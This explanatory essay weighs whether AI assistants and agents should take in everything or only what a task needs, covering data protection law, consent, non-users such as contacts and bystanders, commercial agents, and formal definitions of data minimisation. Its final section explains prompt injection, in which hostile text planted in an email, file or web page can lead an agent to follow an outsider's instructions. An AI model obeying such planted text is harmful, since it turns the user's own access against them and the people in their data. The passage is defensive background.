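# Should an AI take in everything or only what its task needs? Sensing, data access and consent

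## What wide and narrow input mean

The input scope of an AI system is the range of things it can sense, open, keep and reuse. For the first popular chatbots, that was mostly what a person typed. Assistants can now watch a screen, listen to a room, read an inbox and carry what they find from one conversation into the next. Many of them are agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and accounts. An agent that books a trip has to see a calendar and pass on passport details. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much else it should be able to see, and their dispute is hard to follow because "access" can mean four different things.

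### Four choices

Sensing means taking in the surroundings through cameras, microphones, screen capture or other sensors. A microphone that a person switches on for one conversation is a narrow input. Cameras and microphones that run all day and record anyone nearby are a wide one. Sensing also covers traces that people leave without meaning to. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built a small demonstration in which a user asks a writing assistant to polish an email to a manager about a raise. While writing, the user deletes a sentence about treatment costs and pauses for 42 seconds on the salary line. With no privacy preference set, the assistant keeps the draft, the record of the editing and whatever it infers from both. With the preferences on, it keeps none of these, and the user gets the same polished email.

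Data access is permission to open stored records such as email, calendars, files and accounts. It might cover one calendar for one task, or whole accounts with no end date. It can also widen after the user agrees to it. In another demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, a user agrees to file access and web search, and six months later an update adds an email sender and a background tracker of the user's behaviour. Unless some check compares the new tools with the original agreement, the assistant can use both as soon as the update ships. Sending email is an action rather than a form of input, and what an agent may do on its own is a separate question from what it may take in, though one connection to an email account can allow both reading and sending.

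An AI system's memory is what it keeps about a person from one session to the next. Suppose someone mentions being vegetarian and short of money, and in a later session asks about restaurants. The assistant could have discarded the first session when it ended, kept it for the user to read but never consulted it again, or recalled it and built a standing model of the person from it. Narrow settings can still keep data for a while. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found that Perplexity kept "temporary" or "incognito" chats for 24 hours, Google's Gemini for 72 hours and Anthropic's Claude for 30 days.

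Reuse is everything a company does with the data beyond the task: training models, choosing advertisements, measuring how a product performs, and human review, in which staff or contractors read the data. Only 6 of the 30 audited products let users opt out of human review. Narrowing reuse need not change the answer a user gets. In a further demonstration from the same paper, a patient asks what a blood pressure reading means, and the conversation also feeds an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug-advertising platform. The patient can switch off all three and receive the same answer, because the answer never depended on them. This shows that an engineer can separate the task from the reuse, but it leaves open whether training on fewer real conversations will make future models worse.

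A system can be wide on one of these scales and narrow on another because each is set separately, though data does tend to move from one to another. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined the feature that connects ChatGPT to outside accounts and noted that if a user had memory turned on, some of the connected data might be stored there. It also noted that training was on by default for ordinary consumers and off by default for certain customers, such as businesses. Two people could therefore give the same assistant access to the same inbox and end up with quite different input scopes.

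### Three systems on the four scales

A clinical note-taker, or ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Its sensing is wide within the room, since it picks up everything, including what the patient mentions about a husband or a neighbour. But it runs only during the appointment. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians tell the patient about the tool at the start, and the patient can refuse it. The notes come from the conversation, so the scribe has little need to open older records.

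Guidance also limits how a scribe's data should be kept and reused. Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the health organisation can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The clinician should remove details about other people that do not belong in the record. NHS England also expects organisations to ensure that the supplier does not use patient data for purposes beyond the patient's care. But a patient could not tell from the appointment whether the supplier was keeping the audio to improve its speech recognition.

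Camera glasses are almost the opposite case. They look like ordinary eyewear but contain cameras, microphones and often an AI assistant, and some have microphones good enough to record conversations the wearer is not part of. Their sensing is therefore wide, but an assistant can answer a question about what is in view without opening an inbox or a bank account.

Where camera glasses sit on keeping and reuse depends on the feature. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* goes through Meta's glasses one function at a time:

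- An ordinary photo stays on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares it. If the wearer has turned on cloud storage, Meta also holds a copy for 30 days, and the company says it does not train on it.
- When the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a picture that never appears in the camera roll. Meta stores it, and contractors may review and label it to train the company's AI.
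- Meta also saves what the wearer says to the assistant. Owners in the European Union can opt out of having the recordings stored, and owners in the United States cannot.

The voice recordings include any background sound. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year by default to improve its products. When Meta's systems detect that the glasses started listening by mistake, the company deletes the recording within 90 days. So two pictures of the same dinner table, taken a minute apart with the same glasses, can be stored and used very differently, and nobody else at the table could tell how each would be handled.

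An always-on agent connected to a person's accounts, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, can have wide input through data access and memory without sensing the room. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user picks which apps the agent connects to and whether it may only read email or also send it. The agent remembers details the user mentioned once, and the user can tell it to forget them. Meta may train its models on the user's interactions unless the user opts out, but it says it does not pass conversations to its advertising systems. These are the company's own descriptions of its product. Meta also plans to bring the agent to its glasses, which would combine wide sensing with wide data access.

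Meta advertises that the agent can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. This is helpful, but it also means the agent keeps a record about people who may never have opened the app.

### Moving dinner with Ana

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Friday's dinner with a friend, Ana. A narrow assistant finds a free evening in the user's calendar, looks up Ana's address, writes to her, and changes the restaurant booking once she agrees. A wide assistant can do all of this and can also see much more.

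| Item | Does the task need it? | Whose information is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A free evening | Yes | The user's |
| Ana's address | Yes | Ana's |
| The restaurant booking | Yes | The user's, and Ana's if it names her |
| Years of messages | No, but a wide assistant could see them | The user's and that of everyone who wrote |
| Ana's remarks about her health | No, but a wide assistant could see them | Ana's |
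| Talk in the room | No, but a wide assistant could hear it | That of whoever is speaking, and of anyone they mention |

The line between what an assistant "needs" and what it "could see" is less firm than it looks in a table. If Ana once wrote that a treatment leaves her exhausted on Thursdays, an assistant that had read the message would avoid proposing a Thursday. Without that knowledge, the assistant can still move the dinner, but it might choose a worse evening. Much of the disagreement about input scope is about how often such details matter and whether they justify opening years of messages.

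Only one row of the table concerns the user alone. Even the narrow assistant handles Ana's information, so narrowing the input reduces what an assistant takes in about other people but rarely eliminates it. These people are non-users, meaning people whose information an AI takes in while someone else uses it. A contact is a non-user who appears in the user's messages, files, photos or calendar, as Ana does. A bystander is a non-user who is physically near a sensing device, such as a flatmate talking in the kitchen while the assistant's microphone is on. One person can be both. Ana would also become a bystander if the user wore camera glasses to the dinner.

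### The legal vocabulary

Most of the legal terms in this debate come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The United Kingdom has its own version. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ana's address, her remarks about her health and a recording of her voice are all personal data.

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and it bears most of the legal duties. With consumer AI, it is not always obvious who the controller is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addresses this in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). A wearer who acts purely for personal or household reasons falls outside the GDPR, although the board reads that exemption narrowly, and posting the footage on a public account would end it. The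 company that provides the AI gets no such exemption. If it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question, it may be a controller too. By the same reasoning, the user who moves a dinner would probably have no GDPR duties to Ana, while the company that runs the assistant might have many.

Data minimisation is the rule that a controller may process only the personal data necessary for a purpose. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies this rule to agents, saying that an organisation should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day. The ICO likens managing an agent's access to least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its present job requires.

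A controller can easily satisfy data minimisation if it describes its purpose vaguely enough. Purpose limitation is meant to prevent this. A controller that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will set purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do. Kochar and colleagues, who give "improving services" as a typical example, would measure necessity against the task the user asked for rather than a purpose the company wrote. In the case of Ana's dinner, "move Friday's dinner" justifies three items in the table, while "provide a personalised assistant" could arguably justify all six.

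Meaningful consent is agreement that is informed, specific, freely given and possible to withdraw. Tapping "allow" on a permission screen may not meet these conditions. The ICO doubts that people can validly give explicit consent to an agent's use of sensitive data, such as health information, unless they have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works properly without that data. Some lawful uses of data do not rely on consent. Under the UK GDPR, the lawful basis for the clinical note-taker is the health service's public task, and the patient's protection comes from being told and being able to refuse.

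Inference, the last of these terms, means working out facts about a person that the person did not disclose. It complicates all four scales because an AI can learn facts that are not stated in the data it opens. Kochar and colleagues ran eight ordinary web searches through a demonstration system, including searches about food benefits, signs of anxiety and the side effects of a diabetes drug. Although none of the searches contained explicit personal data, the system assembled a profile covering the searcher's health, money, housing, mental health and job status. An assistant that never opens Ana's messages could still notice that she has cancelled three dinners in a row, each on the day of a hospital appointment in the user's shared calendar.

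### Three positions

When the ICO consulted people about agents, many wanted users or organisations to choose at the start what an agent may access for a given purpose. Others preferred to give the agent a wider variety of information from the start, because context helps it learn and perform.

Supporters of wide input hold that an assistant serves people best when it can take in most of what goes on in their lives, with controls on what it then does. Supporters of confinement hold that it should get only what the present task requires, since it cannot leak or misuse information it never had. A third position draws on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. On this view, it might be proper for the assistant to use Ana's remarks about her health to help pick the evening, but not to send them to the restaurant or add them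 to a training dataset.

The three positions part on these questions:

- How much better does an AI do its work when it knows more about the person, and does the gain require everything or only the right few facts?
- Does an agent with wide access keep to what the task needs, even when someone has planted text in an email to make it follow an outsider's instructions (an attack known as prompt injection)?
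- Can users give meaningful consent to access whose later uses they cannot foresee?
- Can contacts and bystanders consent at all, and can a user agree on their behalf?
- Which rules would protect people where consent does not?

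## The case for letting an AI take in everything

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described an ideal AI that could draw on a person's whole life. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, the transcript of a 2025 event, he is asked how AI should adapt to different users. He says the ideal would be "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". Context is the material a model can consult while it works, and a trillion tokens (fragments of words) would be hundreds of billions of words. The context would include every conversation the person had ever had, every book and email they had read, everything they had looked at, and the data from their other accounts. It would keep growing over the person's life, while the model itself would never change. Companies would do the same with their own data. Altman said nobody could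 build this yet and that he considered other designs compromises.

By August 2026 Altman was describing something closer to a product. In an interview reported by the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, he imagined a version of ChatGPT that would watch the user's screen, sit in on meetings and calls, and remember all of it. If the user were drafting a sales pitch, it could bring in the customer's history and suggest edits. Altman expected it to become useful within six months. He acknowledged the worry about surveillance and said users would control what it could access. OpenAI had already released a narrower feature for Macs, Computer History, which logs clicks, typing and switches between apps but takes no screenshots.

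Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, puts more weight on sensing. In Meta's July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, he argued that an AI that "knows us deeply" would be by far the most useful kind. He expected glasses to become people's main computers because they "can see what we see, hear what we hear" and interact with the wearer throughout the day. In a longer essay from August 2026, quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), he promised everyone an agent that would work "24/7" on their relationships, health, career and finances. Critics called that essay fantastical.

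*Everything is Recorded Now* (Haber, 2026) makes a similar case for companies. Haber, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, describes software built on recorded conversation as a large business opportunity, so his firm could profit if companies take his advice. He argues mainly by analogy with new employees, who learn how a company works by sitting in meetings rather than by reading its internal wiki. Much of what they need to know, such as how colleagues handle unusual cases, comes up in conversation and is then lost. Haber thinks an AI that has taken in two years of internal discussion is a better assistant than one that has read only the documents. Executives could also have an AI attend the meetings they miss and flag what matters.

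His evidence is mostly his own experience with a note-taking tool. He also spends much of the essay arguing that recording at work is "too hard to stop", which may be true but is not a reason to want it.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these statements amount to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Good help depends on facts that the user does not think to mention.
2. Nobody can list in advance which facts will matter.
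3. Help that arrives before the user asks for it needs continuous input.
4. So an assistant with narrow input cannot give the most valuable help.

Suppose a user arranging dinner with Ana has forgotten her message about the treatment that exhausts her on Thursdays. The user won't mention this in the request, so an assistant that relies on the request alone cannot know about it.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, express this limit mathematically. Let S be the user's situation, H everything the system has received about the user, and A the action it takes. Then:

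I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Information about this particular user can affect the system's action only through H, so the action cannot reflect the user's situation more closely than H does. A better model can make better use of H but cannot add facts about the user that H lacks.

Suppose Ana's bad day is equally likely to be any of the five weekdays. If H contains nothing about the treatment, an assistant that picks a weekday without asking her will choose the bad one a fifth of the time, however capable the model is. Ana's message supplies all of the missing information, about 2.3 bits, while the thousands of other messages in the inbox supply none. Talebirad and colleagues accept that more input allows more personal help only if it bears on the task, and that even then the system may fail to use it.

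The inequality also holds regardless of how a fact got into H. A narrow assistant could write to Ana and offer three evenings, and her reply would become part of H. Asking might work better than reading old messages, because Ana knows her current treatment schedule and the message may be out of date. But she might not want to explain her health again, or she might accept a Thursday to be polite. The claim about unmentioned facts is therefore most convincing where nobody would think to ask or asking would be awkward.

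The best part of the argument is probably that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. If the user had set up the assistant a year ago, before Ana's treatment started, it would have been sensible to give it only the calendar, the address book and restaurant bookings. Next time the detail that matters might be a shellfish allergy, or that her former husband works at the new restaurant. Any list long enough to cover all of these would cover nearly everything.

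However, this shows only that the assistant should be able to search the messages when the dinner comes up. It could look for Ana's name and any mention of evenings, then use only the one relevant line. It would still need permission to search the whole archive, which is much broader than access to one calendar, but it would not need to read the archive beforehand. Talebirad and colleagues argue that a system has to select anyway, since it may have far more history than it can use in a single decision. Their prototype assistant, Organizm, starts from short index files and opens the detailed ones only when a task needs them.

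Broad access could also let an AI help without being asked. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, written for OpenAI in 2025, Simo argued that the real breakthrough would come when assistants understood people's goals and helped without waiting for a prompt, as the human assistants of wealthy people have always done. Suppose Ana emails on Wednesday to say that the hospital has moved her treatment to Friday. An agent that checks new email could spot the clash with Friday evening's plans and suggest another evening before the user had opened the message. An assistant that waits for instructions would do nothing, because the user would not yet know about the change.

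So unprompted help does need continuous input, but in this case from only one source, and a microphone in the kitchen would add nothing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives similar examples: an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a television that has dropped by $300 since the user bought it, and a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. An agent could catch each of these by watching one or two accounts and, for the television, a shop's public prices.

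The conclusion is therefore stronger than the steps support. Narrow input rules out some help, and the user cannot always tell what they are missing. But it doesn't follow that the missing help is the most valuable kind, or that only an assistant that takes in everything could provide it. For Ana's dinner, the gain is a better choice of evening. Someone managing two jobs and a parent's medical care might gain much more, and researchers can measure how much more.

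### Disability and a person's own records

Disabled people have reasons beyond convenience to want wide sensing. A blind person can point a camera at a menu and ask for a spoken description, which is a narrow use. But they cannot ask about a hazard they don't know is there, such as a scooter lying across the pavement, so a device can warn them only if it is already running.

Memory aids raise a similar problem. A person with memory loss may not know which moments they will need later, and may be unable to tell an assistant afterwards what they have forgotten. Talebirad and colleagues mention SenseCam, an earlier wearable camera, as one attempt to support memory by capturing daily life.

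These needs require the AI to take in and keep different things, though. A hazard warning requires constant sensing, but the device could discard each image within seconds and would not need access to the wearer's inbox. A memory aid has to keep much of what it records, but it could store the recordings on the wearer's own device. Neither need is a reason for the maker to train models on the recordings.

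The other argument is about freedom. Zuckerberg writes that building a free society requires empowering people as much as possible, and that people should direct AI towards what they value in their own lives. On this view, someone who may reread their own email should also be free to have a program read it for them. It would be paternalistic for a developer or regulator to forbid this because the person might regret it.

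Talebirad and colleagues also object that the companies behind watches and health platforms often restrict exports of the sleep, activity and stress data they already record. The wearer may therefore have no practical way to pass this data to an assistant they have chosen. They have already given up the privacy but get only part of the benefit. People also have good reason to want such records. Talebirad and colleagues cite a review of 138 randomised studies, in which encouraging people to monitor their progress towards a goal made them more likely to reach it.

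This is persuasive for sleep data, which mostly concern one person. An inbox is harder because other people wrote much of it. Few would say the user wrongs Ana by rereading her messages, but if an assistant reads them, a company's computers usually process them too, and the company may keep what its system infers. Talebirad and colleagues would prefer to process as much as possible on the user's device, which could then record continuously without constantly uploading the recordings. The two best-known consumer agents of late 2026, however, run mainly in the cloud.

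### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays with the user's card. It keeps working after the user closes the app. By the end of the month, it could also connect to a range of small-business tools, according to *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026). Meta says Muse offers ideas "proactively"; for example, it might turn a recipe video the user has saved into a shopping list. A separate system gives Muse time-limited permissions and asks the user before Muse does anything consequential.

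In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Muse into his inbox, and it found an important message he had missed. He also called handing over his data a significant leap of faith.

OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks after Muse. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, each dot has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work. The user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. In December, OpenAI was developing a way for dots to take notes and answer questions privately during meetings, which would bring them closer to the assistant Altman had described in August.

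When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. During this research, a dot's tools are read-only. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) explains that the dot therefore cannot send messages, alter connected apps or control a browser. This is a sensible protection against unwanted actions, but it doesn't limit what the dot takes in, so it won't reassure someone who objects to an agent reading their correspondence.

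Meta's Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says it has no advertising. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and about a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

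Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a dot on a personal account used to require a ChatGPT plan starting at $100 a month. Since 2 December, the $20 plan has included one. Subscribers in the United States can let a dot buy things for them, but must approve every purchase.

### Who profits, and when to switch it off

Altman, Zuckerberg, Simo and Haber all have something to gain if people share more with AI. That doesn't refute their argument, which anyone can check without trusting them, but it is a good reason to look at what their companies would do with the information.

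Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. It has promised to keep Muse conversations away from that business, but Constantin points out that this is only a policy until Meta ships a planned confidential version, in which Meta itself could not see what happens in the user's workspace. Presumably Meta could change the policy before then.

The planned sales fee creates another conflict of interest, which would remain even if Meta kept conversations away from advertisers. Suppose the restaurant cannot move the booking, and the user asks Muse to find somewhere else for dinner with Ana. One suitable restaurant pays Meta a fee and another does not. Detailed information about the user's budget and Ana's tastes would help Muse choose well for them, but it would also help Muse make the paying restaurant look like the obvious choice. There is no evidence here that Meta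 does this, but Osmonbekov observes that agents like Muse give the company greater influence over which sellers people find.

A subscription business has less reason to steer purchases and more reason to keep people from leaving. Altman told the 2025 audience that OpenAI wanted to be people's "core AI subscription", and that once an AI knew them, they would want to use it in many other services. Keverenge suggests that Dots make sense for people who already work in ChatGPT, because a dot can use what ChatGPT remembers and the user need not brief a separate app. But a user who leaves has to start again, and after five years of wide input, that might make someone accept a price rise or worse privacy terms. Altman told would-be rivals that they were welcome to build something better, but a better product from a newcomer would still lack those five years of memory.

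Portable records would reduce this problem. Organizm, for instance, stores what it knows in ordinary files that the user can inspect, edit, delete or take elsewhere. A supporter of wide input could accept the whole complaint about profit and lock-in and respond by demanding that users hold their own data.

The objection that an assistant can be useful without always being on is harder to answer. Even supporters of wide input make exceptions. Computer History users choose which apps it covers and can pause it, and Haber expects companies to ban recording in sensitive legal and personnel meetings. One of the researchers behind Organizm used it for six months without wearables or continuous capture, adding the calendar, then deadlines and later finances, each for a specific purpose. This shows that an assistant can start with limited data and take in more when there is a reason to, though one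 person's experience cannot show that this would suit everyone.

Supporters can reply that people would have to know in advance when to switch the assistant on, and that it is often most useful at moments nobody predicted. This reply seems decisive for a blind person crossing a road. It is much weaker for Ana's dinner, where a missed detail means a tired guest or one more email to change the date. A microphone left on all week in case something useful comes up also picks up the flatmate's phone calls.

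## The case for confining an AI to its task

For Ana's dinner, supporters of confinement would give the assistant only the calendar, her address and the restaurant booking. Their arguments come from data protection law, computer security and AI safety, and none depends on the others. Someone who trusts Meta or OpenAI completely may not care about the legal argument but still worry that a stranger could plant instructions in an email. Someone with neither concern may still not want a very capable AI to know which arguments persuade them.

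### What the British and Spanish regulators ask for

Data minimisation was law before AI agents existed, so regulators have had to work out what it requires of software that chooses its own steps. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* that the ICO was the first data protection regulator to address this, in January 2026, although the ICO's report is not formal guidance.

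The ICO wants organisations to set a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, and to choose the tools and databases the agent can reach to suit that purpose. An organisation can also mask personal details, or have the agent ask a person before opening them. It should check whether the agent might infer something like a health condition. If so, it must either restrict the inference or have a proper legal basis for it and make people aware of it. Some people the ICO consulted suggested giving an agent little access at first and adding more once it had proved reliable, much as the Organizm researcher did.

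Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, says in its guide for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), that agents should collect only the data strictly necessary for the work they support. It borrows the "need to know" principle from the handling of classified information. For example, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list, which would also give it everyone else's details.

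The AEPD applies this to each step of a task as well as to the whole. An agent that answers email automatically needs the recipient's name to send a message but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending. The AEPD treats memory similarly, with separate memories for separate jobs, fixed deletion dates and, in some cases, a way to switch memory off. A customer-service agent might do better if it remembers past complaints, but the AEPD asks whether it needs to remember who made them.

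In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie applies the same approach to an imaginary assistant that runs a home's heating, blinds and car charger. It can tell from motion or door sensors whether anyone is in, so it must not access a security camera image to set the thermostat. It gets short-lived keys to each device and keeps its working memory only for one week's run. Navaie expects the house to stay just as comfortable, which is plausible for heating, a narrow job that needs only a few sensors.

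These documents are mostly written for organisations, and the AEPD expressly excludes private use at home. They contain no guidance on how much of an inbox a person should open to an assistant. The company behind the assistant may still have duties as a data controller.

A company also cannot blame the agent. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation, who said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator also opened a six-week call for evidence. In May, the ICO (2026) had listed dedicated guidance on agents among its plans for 2026/27.

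### A formal definition of minimal input

"Necessary" is a vague word, but researchers have given it a fairly exact meaning. Let X be everything the assistant could take in, S some part of X, and P(S) how well the assistant does the task with S alone. Choose a tolerance e, the loss of performance one is willing to accept. Then S is minimal if

P(S) ≥ P(X) − e

and no smaller set meets the same condition.

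Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, apply a version of this to training data. They look for the fewest entries a developer can keep without raising the trained model's error by more than a fixed amount. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, look for the most private version of a user's message that still gets an acceptable answer.

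In the example of Ana's dinner, which data counts as minimal depends on the tolerance, e. Let P be the chance that the assistant moves the dinner to a day that suits her. Suppose, as before, that her bad day is equally likely to be any of the five weekdays. With access to everything, including her message about the treatment, P is 1. With only the calendar, her address and the booking, P is 0.8, and if any of those three is missing, the assistant can't do the job at all. If e is 0.25, the three items are minimal. If e is 0.1, they aren't enough, and the assistant also needs the line about her treatment.

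The formula doesn't determine which tolerance to choose. That depends on how much a tired guest matters compared with opening Ana's messages, and Ana and the user might well disagree. The formula also gives every item equal weight, so a remark about an illness counts the same as a street address. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ranking messages according to how much they reveal.

Experiments suggest that a task often needs only a small part of the available data. Ganesh and colleagues cut records from a bank's telemarketing campaign to 18.75% of their original size, which reduced accuracy by 2%. Cutting them to 6.25% reduced it by 5%. Zhou and colleagues deleted personal details from real conversations with chatbots. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the details and make a further 8.6% vaguer (as when "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") before a judge model found the answer worse.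 With a much smaller model, they could delete only 19.3%. So the amount of information a task needs depends partly on the model, and in this experiment the stronger model needed less.

The 85.7% is so high partly because the researchers' software put the deleted names and places back into the finished answer. GPT-5 could draft a polite email to "[NAME1]", but the software on the user's side still needed a record that this was Ana. The figure is therefore better evidence about how much data a company's model needs than about how much the whole system needs.

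Finding the minimal set is also awkward, because testing whether an item matters means comparing the results with and without it, and that requires having the item. For example, an assistant that checks whether it needs Ana's messages by reading them has already accessed them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of minimisation in machine learning, makes the same point about feature selection, the standard way of discarding irrelevant columns of data. The method assumes that the collector already holds everything, so it gives no protection at the moment of collection.

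The model can't simply be left to decide what it needs, either. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details they could do without, the models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them entirely. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of what agents acquire while they work, people set the limits by hand. For each item, they asked whether the agent could complete the task correctly without it, and they excluded anything useful only for confirmation or extra context. In a deployed system, the researchers would have the workflow's owner decide with someone like a privacy reviewer. That is practical in an office, but a person using an AI to arrange dinner has no privacy reviewer to consult.

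A small set of data is not always private. Ganesh and colleagues could often reconstruct what they had removed, because facts about a person tend to be correlated. In a test with images of handwritten digits, a standard method for filling gaps restored missing parts of the pictures. Minimisation reduces what an assistant holds about Ana, but the assistant may still be able to guess the rest.

### "Help with my life"

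The definition works only if the task is definite. If the company's stated purpose is "help with my life", it covers thousands of possible tasks, and the assistant is supposed to stay within the tolerance on each.

If the assistant would fall short on even one task without a particular item in X, such as Ana's remarks about her health, then no set that leaves out that item is good enough (assuming that extra information never makes the assistant worse). If this is true of every item, the only set that is good enough is X itself. The company can then collect all of it and still correctly say that it collects only what its purpose requires.

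Such tasks are easy to think of. The talk in the kitchen would matter if the user later asked what the flatmate had said about the rent, and a ten-year-old email would matter if the user were writing a memoir. One could soften the rule to require only that the assistant do well on average. The assistant would then drop rarely useful items, because losing one barely lowers its average across thousands of tasks, but those items might include Ana's shellfish allergy.

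Years before anyone had an AI agent, European regulators' joint working party criticised "improving user's experience" and "future research" as vague descriptions of a purpose, as Hunton's *Purpose limitation clarity at last* recounts. Asking an agent to "help with my life" is surely no more specific.

The EU's highest court has also limited how much data use a broad purpose can justify. *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a complaint by an Austrian Facebook user who said he had seen adverts aimed at gay people although he had never shared anything about his sexuality on the platform. According to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*, the court held that a social network cannot use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without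 distinction as to type". So minimisation can still limit what a company does with data after it has named its purpose. But the ruling concerned advertising, which few users ask for, and the use of old and varied data is easier to justify for a personal assistant. The ruling also came four years after Austrian courts first heard the complaint.

### Can anyone know an agent's steps in advance?

Critics say minimisation is impossible. National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) describes an agent told to "map regional market sentiment". The agent decides as it goes which websites to visit, so nobody can know beforehand whether it will encounter personal data. Another agent might start by counting someone's steps and end up inferring burnout or a heart condition. Under the GDPR, the controller has to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the original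 purpose, and an agent can't stop halfway through its reasoning to do a legal assessment. The article concludes that rigid minimisation is no longer feasible if society wants what these systems can do.

Defenders of the present law reply, as the article also reports, that the controller can declare a broad objective at the start. This would make the agent lawful, but only by again accepting a purpose as broad as "help with my life".

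An assistant can know what its task is without knowing every step in advance. If it is asked to reschedule a dinner, it may not know whether it will have to phone the restaurant, but it can know that it doesn't need the user's bank statements. Kochar and colleagues would therefore set the limit by what the user has authorised rather than by the company's purpose. The user's request is usually much narrower, and the company can't widen it by rewriting a privacy policy.

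Organisations can go further, since they know what job they are giving an agent. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends assessing every data field an agent can access before putting the agent into use. For instance, an agent that chooses suppliers may not need entire litigation files if a risk score for each supplier would be enough.

It is also possible to decide along the way. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, built a program that asks for one fact at a time and stops when it has enough. They explain the idea with a simplified loan decision. Job, location and income each get a value between −1 and 1, and the bank approves the loan if this score is zero or more:

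score = job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

An applicant whose job value is 1 will score at least zero whatever their location and income values, so the program needs no other data. An applicant with a job value of −0.9 could score anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1, so the program needs more information. If the location value is 1, the best possible score is −0.9, and the program can refuse the loan without using the applicant's income. In tests on several prediction tasks, people could sometimes disclose as little as 10% of their information without making the predictions less accurate, though the amount needed varied from person to person.

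An assistant could work in a similar way, starting with the calendar and requesting more when it gets stuck. But the loan program can prove that the missing facts won't change the result because its formula is fixed, while no assistant can prove that an unread message from Ana is irrelevant. Supporters of wide input start from this same difficulty. Confinement doesn't remove it, so confining an assistant means accepting that it will sometimes choose a worse evening.

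Kochar and colleagues list other open problems. One is working out which data a request in ordinary language requires. A second is keeping facts that an agent reads for one purpose out of its reasoning about another. A third is that an agent must often get permission to use a tool before anyone knows which data it will need, and asking the user every time would be a nuisance.

The user's task can also be too broad. Muse and Dots both look for ways to help without a specific request, and a user who tells an agent to "deal with anything that comes up" has set a task as broad as "help with my life". An assistant could split this into smaller standing jobs, each with its own access. For example, watching for an unexpected rise in the internet bill needs access to one account. But a user with fifty such jobs would still have given the assistant access to most of their life, even if each permission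 was reasonable.

### Least privilege and planted instructions

The security argument applies whatever the company intends and however it words its purposes. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, mainly because restricting a program's access limits the damage from an accident or error. It also limits what can be done by an attacker who takes over the program and inherits its access.

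Language models are unusually easy for attackers to manipulate. In ordinary software, a programmer can keep instructions separate from data. A language model receives both as text and can't reliably tell its user's request from a sentence in a document it is reading. Prompt injection exploits this. The AEPD distinguishes direct attacks, in which someone gives the model the hostile text themselves, from indirect ones, in which they leave it in an email, file or web page for the agent to find. Some indirect attacks work as soon as the agent processes a message, even if the user never opens it or clicks on anything.

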